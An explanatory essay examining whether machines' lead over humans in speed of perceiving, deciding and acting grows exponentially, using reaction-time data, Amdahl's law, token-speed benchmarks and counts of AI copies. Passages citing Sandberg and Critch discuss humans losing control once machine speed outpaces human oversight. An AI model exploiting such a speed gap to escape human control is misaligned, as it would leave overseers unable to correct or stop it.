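# Is the Gap Between Human and Machine Ability to Act on the World Growing Exponentially?

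## What the claim says and how it can be measured

The claim is that machines perceive, decide and act faster than people, and that their lead grows exponentially. Something grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. A lead that doubles every year is about a thousand times as large after ten years. A perceive-decide-act loop is one full cycle of taking in information, choosing an action and carrying it out. A driver braking for a child runs such a loop, and so does a thermostat. The strong version of the claim is that the time a machine needs for one loop keeps shrinking at a steady percentage rate, while the time a human needs stays roughly the same as it has always been.

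The claim has no standard statement, but versions of it circulate in online discussions of AI, often based on a comparison of transistors with neurons. The closest published version is in Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on what happens when computation keeps getting faster. Sandberg warns of "cybernetic gaps" between the speed of computation and the human ability to control it, and of "ethical gaps" between computation and the human world that has to choose its goals. He describes both as growing, but he does not say that they grow exponentially. He uses that term for a narrower quantity, the number of operations per second that a dollar buys. He also points out that signals already travel close to the speed of light, and that motors and other moving parts respond slowly however fast the processor controlling them is.

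Sandberg's worry comes from control theory, the study of systems that steer other systems. The classic case is James Watt's governor. The lecture notes *The New World* explain that it senses the speed of a steam engine and moves a valve to slow the engine down. If a controller reacts late, the error has changed by the time it makes the correction. For example, a helmsman who reacts late turns the wheel too far, then too far back, and the boat swings from side to side.

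A simple textbook model shows how abruptly control can fail. Suppose an error, left alone, grows exponentially at a rate *a*, and the controller pushes back in proportion to the error it registered τ seconds ago. If *a* × τ is 1 or more, no strength of push will steady the system. A person with a delay of 250 milliseconds (ms) can barely control an error that doubles every 180 ms, and cannot control one that doubles every 170 ms. Sandberg says the controller in such cases tends to "fall off". His political example is an empire whose army takes longer to reach a rebellious province than the province takes to fortify itself. A gap in speed can therefore cause a loss of control once it crosses a threshold, whether or not it keeps growing exponentially.

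### Four quantities

"Ability to act" is too vague to plot. It covers at least four measurable quantities, which can change independently of one another.

Latency is the time from an event to the response. Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time. If a thousand clerks each take a day to answer a letter, they answer a thousand letters a day. Hiring another thousand clerks doubles the throughput, but the latency is still one day.

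A different sort of measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a machine can finish unaided with a stated probability, usually 50%. Researchers express this length as the time a human expert would need for the same task. The time horizon doesn't measure how fast the machine works, so a system with a time horizon of one day might finish a task of that length in ten minutes or in a week.

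Physical or economic effect is the resulting change in the world, such as goods moved, crashes avoided or money earned. It matters most and is the hardest to attribute, since people act through machines too. It can also stay the same while electronics get much faster. In one of Sandberg's examples, an airbag's control unit has 15 to 30 ms from the start of a crash to decide whether to deploy the airbag. Dedicated electronics could do that in the early 1970s, and faster computing since then has mostly made the decision more sophisticated.

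### Why the form of the gap matters

Even after the quantity to measure is chosen, "the gap" can mean two things. The gap ratio is the machine's rate divided by the human's rate for the same activity. The gap difference is one side's figure minus the other's, in stated units. For example, a human might need 250 ms per action, while a machine starts at the same speed and halves its time per action every year, with each starting a new action as soon as the last one ends.

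| Year | Machine's time per action | Gap ratio | Difference in actions per second | Difference in time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 ms | 1 | 0 | 0 ms |
| 1 | 125 ms | 2 | 4 | 125 ms |
| 2 | 62.5 ms | 4 | 12 | 187.5 ms |
| 5 | 7.8 ms | 32 | 124 | 242.2 ms |
| 10 | 0.24 ms | 1,024 | 4,092 | 249.76 ms |
| 20 | 0.00024 ms | 1,048,576 | 4,194,300 | 249.9998 ms |

After *t* years the ratio is 2^*t*, the difference in actions per second is 4 × (2^*t* − 1), and the difference in time is 250 × (1 − 2^−*t*) ms. The ratio grows exponentially, and the difference in actions per second soon grows at almost the same pace. The difference in time can never exceed 250 ms, because the machine cannot respond before the event, and it reaches 97% of that limit by year five. After that, a customer waiting for a single answer would notice almost no further improvement, but a rival trying to match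 the machine action for action would have to act twice as fast each year.

The gap also depends on how fast human ability grows. If the machine were always twice as fast as the human and both doubled their speed every year, the difference in actions per second would double every year while the ratio stayed at 2. For the ratio to grow exponentially, the machine's growth rate has to exceed the human's by a steady margin.

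Charts also cause confusion, because on an ordinary scale an exponential looks flat for a long time and then shoots upward, and where it seems to bend depends on the chart's height. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, such as ten, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every year grows tenfold about every 3.3 years. If the line becomes less steep, the percentage growth rate is falling, even if the quantity still grows by more each year.

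Growth that has been exponential so far may not stay exponential. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the growth rate equals the initial rate multiplied by the share of the ceiling still unused. At 1% of its ceiling, the curve is therefore only 1% below the exponential it resembles, a gap too small to detect in noisy data. With an initial doubling time of one year, the curve takes about three and a half years to go from 1% to 10% of the ceiling and roughly three more to reach half, when the growth rate has fallen by half and only one doubling remains.

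Sandberg had this problem when he fitted S-curves to historical data on operations per second per dollar, because the data were compatible with widely different ceilings. His median estimate left room for about 20 more orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of growth, and he gave a 95% chance that there was room for more than five.

### The human baseline

The simplest measure of human speed is the time a person takes to press a button when something appears on a screen. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand and found a mean of 231 ms, or 213 ms after subtracting monitor and mouse delays. Detecting the stimulus took about 131 ms of that, and producing the movement took the rest. Reactions slowed by 0.55 ms per year of age. Other large studies they list have averages from 233 to 397 ms, partly because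 equipment can add up to 100 ms. The round figure of 250 ms in the worked example matches the average for healthy volunteers in *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances*, who responded faster to sounds (211 ms).

Pressing a button involves hardly any deciding. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* cites two large studies in which people choosing among four responses took longer, averaging between roughly 550 and 730 ms. A quarter of a second is therefore close to the minimum for a human loop, and most loops that matter take much longer.

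Researchers disagree about whether human reaction times have changed since the nineteenth century. Francis Galton recorded averages of 181 to 189 ms between 1884 and 1893. Woods and colleagues attribute the slower modern figures to computer delays and to the way Galton selected his data, and they conclude that people today are as fast as the Victorians. Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015), in *The Victorians were still faster than us*, reanalysed large British samples of young adults and maintain that reactions have slowed. The dispute hardly matters for the gap between humans and machines. Galton's fastest average and the slowest modern one differ by a factor of 2.2 over more than a century, and a machine that halves its time every year improves by that factor in about fourteen months. Practice does not seem to help people much. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering,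 and Traumatic Brain Injury* reports no learning effect when volunteers repeated the test, though some other studies have found small gains.

Reaction time measures latency. For throughput, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, which is that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The paper's leading example is a typist who manages 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a similar rate. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits, and a record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds,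 or 11.8 bits per second. The activities in the paper's survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects.

The figure of ten bits per second depends heavily on what it counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second. For typing, this includes which key is pressed but not small variations in how the finger strikes it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, treat estimates of this kind as accurate to about an order of magnitude. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher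 rates. Ten bits per second is therefore a fair baseline for typing or playing a strategy game, but probably a poor one for crossing a rocky field.

*Living Together* (Neil Lawrence, 2017) compares the rates at which humans and machines compute and communicate. It focuses on the "embodiment factor", an entity's computing power divided by its communication bandwidth. For a desktop computer, Lawrence uses 10 billion calculations per second and a billion bits per second, which gives a factor of about 10. For a person, he uses about 10^18 calculations per second, which is what simulating the brain might require, and 100 bits per second of communication. This gives a factor of 10^16. On this account, people can communicate only a minute fraction of what they compute.

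Lawrence's table also implies that machines communicate ten million times faster than people. His text puts the ratio at around a hundred million, using 60 bits per second for the human and an unspecified number of gigabits for the machine. The later lecture notes in *The New World* use ten million. Slides by Lawrence (2026) show 2,000 bits per minute for a person and 600 billion, presumably for a machine, a ratio of 300 million. The rise from ten million to 300 million partly reflects a faster machine, but a factor of three comes only from a lower estimate of the human rate.

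None of these ratios measures ability to act. The figure of a billion bits per second is what a cable can carry, useful or not, whereas Zheng and Meister's figure of ten bits per second counts only human behaviour that matters to the task. If we compare raw capacity on both sides, the machines' lead disappears, because Zheng and Meister put the human senses at about a billion bits per second as well.

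### Speed relative to the environment

Zheng and Meister come close to making the full claim. They write that machines operate at much higher rates than people, and will excel at any task people now perform "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". As evidence of the present lead, they note that tournaments in the video game StarCraft limit robots to a rate of actions that humans can sustain. This is good evidence because both sides use the same controls in the same game. The inference from computing power to success at any task is much weaker, because computing power is only an input, and what machines can achieve with it depends partly on how fast the rest of the world responds.

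In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter worked through that dependence for an agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. If the agent and its surroundings speed up by the same factor, nothing changes except relative to an outside clock. Speeding up only the surroundings has the same effect as slowing down the agent. Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to think about each observation but fewer new observations per unit of its own time, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much an agent can extract from a fixed amount of information by thinking longer.

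How much a machine's speed matters therefore depends on its environment. Where machines mostly respond to other machines, they set the pace, and a person falls behind even with unchanged reflexes. But a machine a thousand times faster than a human spends most of its time waiting if its environment consists of falling objects, growing cells or other people. Zheng and Meister note that roads were designed for drivers who process ten bits per second. They expect that infrastructure for much faster machines will eventually replace those roads, and that people should then stay off it, as snails should stay off highways today.

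### Amdahl's law

Waiting has a precise arithmetic. The computer designer Gene Amdahl set out the argument behind it in 1967, for computers that share a job among several processors, and it applies to any job in which only some of the steps get faster. Let the whole job take one unit of time. A share *p* of it speeds up by a factor *s*, so that this part now takes *p*/*s*. The remainder still takes 1 − *p*. The speedup of the whole is the old time divided by the new:

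speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 90% of a job becomes a thousand times faster, the job takes 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 of its original time, which makes it about 9.9 times faster overall. If the same 90% becomes a million times faster, the whole job is still just under 10 times faster. The total speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the job that gets faster, because the rest takes as long as before.

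If the fast part doubles in speed every year, as in the earlier example, the whole job runs 1.8 times faster after one year, 3.1 times after two, 7.8 times after five and 9.9 times after ten. The speed of the whole job follows an S-shaped logistic curve, even though the fast part improves exponentially. Someone who measured only the fast part would see a straight line on a logarithmic chart throughout.

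The ceiling holds only as long as the slow part stays the same size. Parallel work can shrink it in some jobs. Sandberg gives the example of adding up a long list of numbers, where many processors can add pairs at once, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which greatly reduces the number of successive steps. Other calculations, such as the paths of three bodies pulling on one another, need each step's result before the next can begin. People can also reorganise a job so that it no longer needs the slow step. If the unaccelerated share falls from 10% to 1%, the ceiling rises from 10 to 100, and if that share keeps halving every year, the ceiling doubles every year. The whole job therefore speeds up exponentially only if the fast part keeps getting faster and the slow part keeps shrinking as a share of the work.

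## Thinking speed: processors, neurons and language models

The biggest figures for the machines' lead come from comparing the basic parts of computers and brains. A modern processor runs at about 1 gigahertz (GHz), which means that its internal clock ticks a billion times per second. A fast neuron fires about 100 times per second. Dividing one by the other gives:

1,000,000,000 / 100 = 10,000,000

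The AI researcher Andrew Critch used this ratio in a 2022 argument aimed at people who doubt that AI could be dangerous. He reasons that if transistors switch ten million times as fast as neurons fire, digital minds may one day think ten million times as fast as people. They would have ten million years of thinking time in each calendar year, and people would look to them like plants or rocks. A human reaction of a quarter of a second would seem to them to last 29 days. Critch shows his listeners a slow-motion video of people on a station platform, which he says is slowed a hundredfold. One reader calculated from the frame rates that it was slowed only about 26-fold. The people still barely seem to move, so the argument has some force even at ratios far below ten million.

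The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named this kind of mind a "speed superintelligence" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* repeats the book's definition, a mind that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and watch a dropped teacup fall toward the carpet for several hours. At a million times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day (passage reprinted in Milan, *On the potential of superfast minds*, 2024).

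Bostrom's arithmetic mostly holds. A reading-time calculator estimates that *Superintelligence* takes 5 hours 45 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, which shrinks to about two seconds at 10,000 times the speed. The teacup example overstates the time a little, since a fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds and would seem to last 75 minutes. But Bostrom assumes the speedup in this passage and works out what it would feel like, while Critch divides 1 GHz by 100 Hz to try to estimate how large it might be.

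Both concern serial speed, which is how fast one mind gets through steps that must follow one another. Adding more minds is no substitute for it. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of ten people searching the internet for a fact at once, who would find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

### From clock cycles to words

Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, accepts both rates but rejects dividing one by the other, because a clock cycle is too short for any useful step of an AI's work. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Erdil's example is Nvidia's A100, whose clock runs at up to 1.41 GHz. Reading or writing a number takes about 30 cycles in the chip's nearest memory and 200 to 350 in the next nearest.

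The main operation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which combines grids of numbers. Even a tiny multiplication takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 cycles, because of these memory delays and the overhead of starting the job. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds.

A language model chains many of these together. It writes text one token at a time, a token being a piece of text that averages roughly three quarters of an English word. To produce a token, the model passes numbers through about 100 layers, and Erdil counts two multiplications per layer that have to wait for the previous one:

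100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

At 20 milliseconds per token, the model generates 50 tokens per second. Each token takes 28 million clock cycles, so even though the processor's clock runs ten million times faster than a neuron fires, the model produces only a fragment of a word in the time a fast neuron takes to fire twice. The chip can serve many other users during the same 20 milliseconds, which raises its throughput, but the model can't generate the next token in any one text until it has finished the last.

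Erdil then calculates how fast the brain could run the leading language models of the day, which needed between 10^11 and 10^12 arithmetic operations per token. He starts from an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, performs about as many, but it uses 700 watts and the brain uses 20. By this estimate, the brain has enough capacity to run those models at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, and Erdil concludes that there was "no meaningful sense" in which they thought faster than people.

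This second step is weaker than the first because it measures total capacity and leaves out the waiting between steps, which his first calculation had shown to matter most. The same division also gives 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second for the H100, many times what he thought a GPU could produce in sequence. People also can't use the brain's spare capacity to write 1,000 tokens per second.

One of Erdil's readers objected that the neuron's firing rate is no better a unit than the clock cycle, because a single firing doesn't complete a thought either. The size of the machine's lead depends heavily on the choice of unit. If we match one matrix multiplication with one round of neural firing, the machine takes 100 microseconds and the brain 10 milliseconds, so the machine is 100 times faster. Nobody knows whether that is the right match. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds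 It, Everyone Dies* (2025), allow 1,000 transistor operations for each neural spike and still find the machine 10,000 times faster. On Erdil's figures, even the smallest matrix multiplication on an A100 takes more than 1,000 cycles, though chips designed for the purpose might need far fewer.

Another reader, an engineer who works on AI chips, described such a design, in which every connection in the network would have its own multiplier so that a whole layer could finish within a few clock cycles. The engineer estimated that this hardware could run about a million times faster than the brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, it would need 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. Erdil replied that a single chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and that the time light takes to cross it would limit the clock to roughly 300 kilohertz. The engineer answered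 that designers would spread the work over thousands of smaller chips, but also thought that nobody would build such hardware, because the same silicon is more profitable when many slower copies of the model share it.

The most useful reply set hardware aside and compared speed only on tasks that both people and language models can do, since a side that can't do a task is neither faster nor slower at it. On those tasks, this reader argued, models were already 10 to 100 times faster than people. Erdil himself had estimated that a model wrote about 20 words in the time a fast typist wrote one. His remaining objection was about quality. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, produced tokens more slowly than its predecessor GPT-3.5 but solved harder problems, and a pocket calculator is faster than either at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

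The clock comparison also doesn't support exponential growth, because the ratio of ten million has grown slowly if at all for twenty years. Neurons have not changed, and processor clock rates rose rapidly only until the mid-2000s, then stalled at a few gigahertz because faster switching produces more heat than a chip can shed. The H100's clock runs at about 1.76 GHz, only a quarter faster than the A100's.

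### The record in tokens per second

Output speed in tokens per second is a better measure, because people also produce words one after another. Zheng and Meister's typist, at 120 words a minute, produces about 2.7 tokens per second. Ordinary speech, at around 150 words a minute, is about 3.3, and reading at 250 words a minute is about 5.6. A rate of 50 tokens per second is about nine times the average reader's and 19 times the typist's, though Erdil called it "not too far from human reading speed".

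Most services for the leading models have stayed near that figure. The *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives measured speeds for autumn 2026. The ten highest-scoring combinations of model and setting ran at 56 to 139 tokens per second, with a median of 85. If we take Erdil's 50 as the starting point, speed rose by a factor of 1.7 in under three years, a doubling time of about 3.7 years. This rate is uncertain because it compares Erdil's estimate of what GPUs could do with later measurements.

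Some services are much faster. In 2025, a version of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) generated 1,500 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. In June 2026, Xiaomi announced more than 1,000 tokens per second from a model with a trillion parameters (*MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed*, 2026). In August, OpenAI previewed up to 750 tokens per second from GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, for a small group of customers (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second.

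| Date | Model and service | Output tokens per second | Multiple of a 120-word-a-minute typist |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Large models on GPUs (Erdil's estimate) | 50 | 19 |
| 2025 | Llama 70B on Cerebras chips | 1,500 | 560 |
| June 2026 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, UltraSpeed | 1,000 | 380 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard (implied) | 54 | 20 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 280 |
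| Autumn 2026 | Ten highest-scoring model settings | 56 to 139 | 21 to 52 |
| Autumn 2026 | Celeris-1, the fastest model listed | 1,581 | 590 |

The speed of ordinary service for the best models has stayed close to flat, while specialised services jumped to about 1,000 tokens per second and have hardly sped up since. After the jump, the size of the model that could run at that speed grew from 70 billion parameters to a trillion in about a year. Work per token probably grew by less, because most trillion-parameter models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

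The jump came from removing a memory bottleneck. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, Er (2026) explains on behalf of Cerebras that a GPU running a large model spends much of its time repeatedly moving the parameters between the chip and separate memory as the model generates text. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of memory, and spreads the model across several of them so the parameters stay on the chips. Removing such a bottleneck gives a large gain only once, so further gains have to come from other changes.

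Language models can also run fast without special chips. Xiaomi used ordinary GPUs and redesigned the model and its software together. The team behind vLLM, a free program for running language models, reports 230 tokens per second for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, over four times what most providers offered for the same model. Speed is therefore partly a commercial decision, and customers pay for it. Xiaomi charged three times the normal price for about ten times the speed. Anthropic's terms were much worse. In February 2026, Simon Willison listed prices for the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that were six times the standard ones, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the fast mode of the later Claude Opus 5 as only about 2.5 times faster than standard.

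A language model has to write its tokens in order, but it can read the words of a text in parallel because they are all already there. The research institute Epoch AI timed this reading by sending prompts of up to about 900,000 tokens and measuring how long the first word of the reply took. GPT-6.1 Sol needed about 15 seconds for 850,000 tokens, and GPT-6 Sol about 17. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 42 hours for the same text. The models were therefore 9,000 to 10,000 times faster, about the same speedup as Bostrom's emulation with the falling teacup.

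The test measured only how fast the models processed the text, not how well they understood it, because Epoch AI told them to reply with the single word "OK". Some models also slow down as the text gets longer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, another 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds when the prompt held 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds when it held a million. For Claude Sonnet 5, they added 0.13 seconds in both cases, probably because Anthropic's design avoids comparing every token with all the earlier ones.

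### From tokens to answers

A model that generates tokens faster may not answer sooner, because it may also generate more of them. Since late 2024, developers have sold reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they reply. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens per second takes more than eight minutes to begin its answer.

Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting comes close to this example. Artificial Analysis measured it at 94 tokens per second and 633 seconds for a complete response. Gemini 4 Carbon at its high setting wrote slightly more slowly, at 89 tokens per second, but finished in 158 seconds and scored slightly higher on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The same pattern appears between settings of a single model. GPT-6 Astra wrote faster at its maximum setting than at its lowest (67 tokens per second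 against 50) but took 356 seconds to respond instead of 12.5. Its index score was also higher at the maximum setting, at 57 compared with 43.

Extra reasoning can easily cancel a gain in speed. Epoch AI found that extended reasoning increased Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times, enough to offset a fourteenfold rise in tokens per second. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 at its lowest setting and 66 at its highest, which used eleven times as many tokens. The highest setting may not improve on the one below it. On the leaderboard later that year, which appears to use a harder version of the index, Fable 5.1 scored 49 at its maximum setting and 50 at the next one down, which took a third of the time.

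Efficiency gains have the opposite effect. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports an Epoch AI finding about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 a model needed 43 million tokens to reach a certain score, and eight months later another model needed only 5 million. If both wrote at the same speed, the later model would reach that score almost nine times as fast. The finding compares two points on one test, so it is weak evidence of the long-run rate, but no recorded gain in tokens per second was as fast over the same months.

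A longer series suggests that this progress may be exponential. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions without letting them write out any reasoning first. GPT-5.5's 50% time horizon was about three minutes of human work, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Artificial Analysis lists a version of that model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as starting its reply in 0.88 seconds. For questions with very short answers, that would make the model about 200 times faster than a person. If response times stay near a second while the time horizon keeps doubling, the gap ratio will also double every year. However, the model is right only half the time at this horizon, and a person who takes three minutes may be right far more often.

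The delay before a language model begins its reply has hardly changed. Eric Jang's *Ultra Instinct* put it at around 500 milliseconds for a typical model in 2025, and at 200 to 400 for smaller ones. The shortest delay on the autumn 2026 leaderboard was 430 milliseconds. Woods and colleagues found that people press a button about 231 milliseconds after seeing a signal, and Jang estimates that speakers in natural conversation respond to each other five to ten times per second. Part of the model's delay is network time, and the button-press comparison is unfair to the model because pressing a button requires no understanding. But the language models people use still take longer to begin a reply than a human conversation partner does.

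Even when a model writes tokens much faster, part of the job takes as long as before. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished GDP-Val, a test of professional tasks, 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode, although it wrote up to 14 times faster. By Amdahl's law, if it wrote 14 times faster throughout, writing tokens took about 88% of the original time, and the rest went on things such as running software tools. Infinitely fast writing would then make the tasks less than nine times faster.

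### What buyers do with faster hardware

Whether machines extend their lead in thinking speed depends partly on demand, since a developer can use better hardware to give quicker replies or to run a larger model that thinks for longer. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett predicted, when GPT-4 was still the leading model, that buyers would mostly choose quality. He pointed out that they already preferred GPT-4 to the quicker GPT-3.5 for much of their work, and that a company replacing its chief executive with an AI would care far more about good decisions than quick ones. He guessed that for the most complex and important tasks the delay would settle within one or two orders of magnitude of a human's, though he called this speculative. He also doubted that speed of thought matters much in itself. A society whose members thought 100 times faster than we do but made one decision a century would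 probably have fewer wars than ours, because it would decide so little.

Barnett's opponent in that exchange expected speed to matter more than quality in many applications. The opponent also argued that, in the longer run, an economy that doubled in size within weeks would have to design and build things too quickly for slow thinkers to run it. Barnett replied that, under the laws of physics, very large models might have the advantage as easily as very fast ones.

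Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that language models could become much faster if anyone wanted them to. The Llama model on Cerebras chips finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds, and Gwern lists ten ways to shorten this. For example, programmers could design a terser language for models to write in, so that a program takes fewer tokens. Developers could train a model to skip most of its written reasoning, or merge several layers into one. Chip makers could etch a finished model's parameters permanently into the circuits, then run the chip at higher clock speeds in a bath of coolant. With everything combined, Gwern would not be surprised by a time of 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster.

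That number is a guess, and it assumes that the gains multiply without interfering with each other. Gwern also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs within milliseconds. A model that fast could write and run a program before a signal could travel to a distant server and back, so the network would become the bottleneck for most users. Competition is an exception, because being faster than an opponent can be enough to win. For example, a robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by seeing which shape the opponent's hand is forming and picking the one that beats it. The robot needs hardly any intelligence to do this, as long as it can perceive, decide and act faster than its opponent.

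Jang, who works for the robot maker 1X, has the more modest goal of machines that keep up with people. He calls chatbots "1Hz intelligence" because they take about a second to respond, whereas people decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet about ten times per second. An assistant that reacted in 100 milliseconds could notice a puzzled face mid-sentence, or open a door for someone walking toward it. But it would also have to remember a long conversation and think hard about what to say, and Jang knows of no model that does all of this well at once. His company would profit from such a model, but his diagnosis fits the measured delays.

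The leading models sold since then support Barnett's view. At their ordinary speeds, they write 21 to 52 times as fast as a good typist, within his range of 10 to 100, and developers keep adding settings that make them slower and more accurate. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode exceeds that range, at up to 280 times the typist's speed. OpenAI is aiming it at urgent work, such as finding the cause of a system failure while the system is still down. Barnett's opponent expected this kind of demand, although the mode was only in limited preview in August 2026.

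Faster hardware can also be used to run more copies of a model at the same speed, as the chip engineer in the argument with Erdil expected, and the growth has been in the number of copies. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second running a model like the Chinese Kimi K2.6, and that this capacity was more than tripling every year.

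## Computing power and the number of AI copies

Developers can copy a trained AI model as easily as any other file. Each running copy needs chips and electricity but no further training, because it starts with everything the original learned. Even if no copy ever thinks faster than today's, the total work machines do could therefore grow exponentially while the number of human workers barely changes. This is the strongest version of the claim, and it defines the gap as the ratio of the work all machines finish in a year to the work people finish.

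*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%.

### How many copies the world can run

Epoch AI estimated that the world could produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second in late 2025. It assumed that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second, about 13 times a good typist's rate. At 35 tokens per second each, roughly 14 million to 570 million AI copies could write at once. The low figure is for copies that have to keep 128,000 tokens of earlier work in view, as programming agents sometimes do, and the high figure is for short requests. Both figures cover only Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assume a model smaller than the best ones.

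If all 8 billion people talked at once, they would produce about 26 billion tokens per second. The high estimate is already three quarters of that.

The copies also use little power. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real programming jobs and measures how many agents a system can serve at a set speed. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Nvidia's GB300 system ran 61,400 agents per megawatt, compared with 2,600 for the older H200. That is about 16 watts per agent on the GB300, slightly less than the 20 watts a human brain uses, though the test leaves out power for cooling and networking. The improvement over the H200 is probably overstated, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 itself while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. Each agent also writes more slowly when more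 of them share a system.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027, each taking ten cognitive actions in the time a person takes one. Together they would work as fast as 500 million people, though he adds that they might have to wait for the physical world, or for the software they use, to respond.

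The number and speed of the AI copies in this picture are less speculative than their genius. Epoch AI's 35 tokens per second is already within Amodei's range of speeds. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents of AI computing power in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has 1.5 million. If its chips are as efficient as the Blackwells, it could run between 4 million and 140 million copies by itself. But current models still lack the quality this picture requires. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

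### How fast the number grows

The number of AI copies grows when companies install more computing power and when a model of a given quality needs less of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, tracks several relevant quantities, including training compute (the amount of calculation used to make one model) and algorithmic efficiency (how much less calculation developers need to train a model as good as last year's). *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) measures the cost over time of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

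| Quantity | Change per year | Doubling or halving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 3× | 7.6 months | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
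| Price of a fixed level of performance | falls 5× to 10× | 3.6 to 5.2 months | Thompson |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Human research effort | 1.04× | 18 years | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |

Growth in installed computing power has been slowing. Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew an average of 3.3-fold a year from 2022 but only tripled in 2025. Its *Data Insights*, using a slightly different measure, puts growth in the most recent year at 2.6-fold. The stock is growing more slowly because sales growth has slowed. The stock is everything sold so far, minus what owners have scrapped, so its growth rate moves toward that of sales. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's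 next generation of chips.

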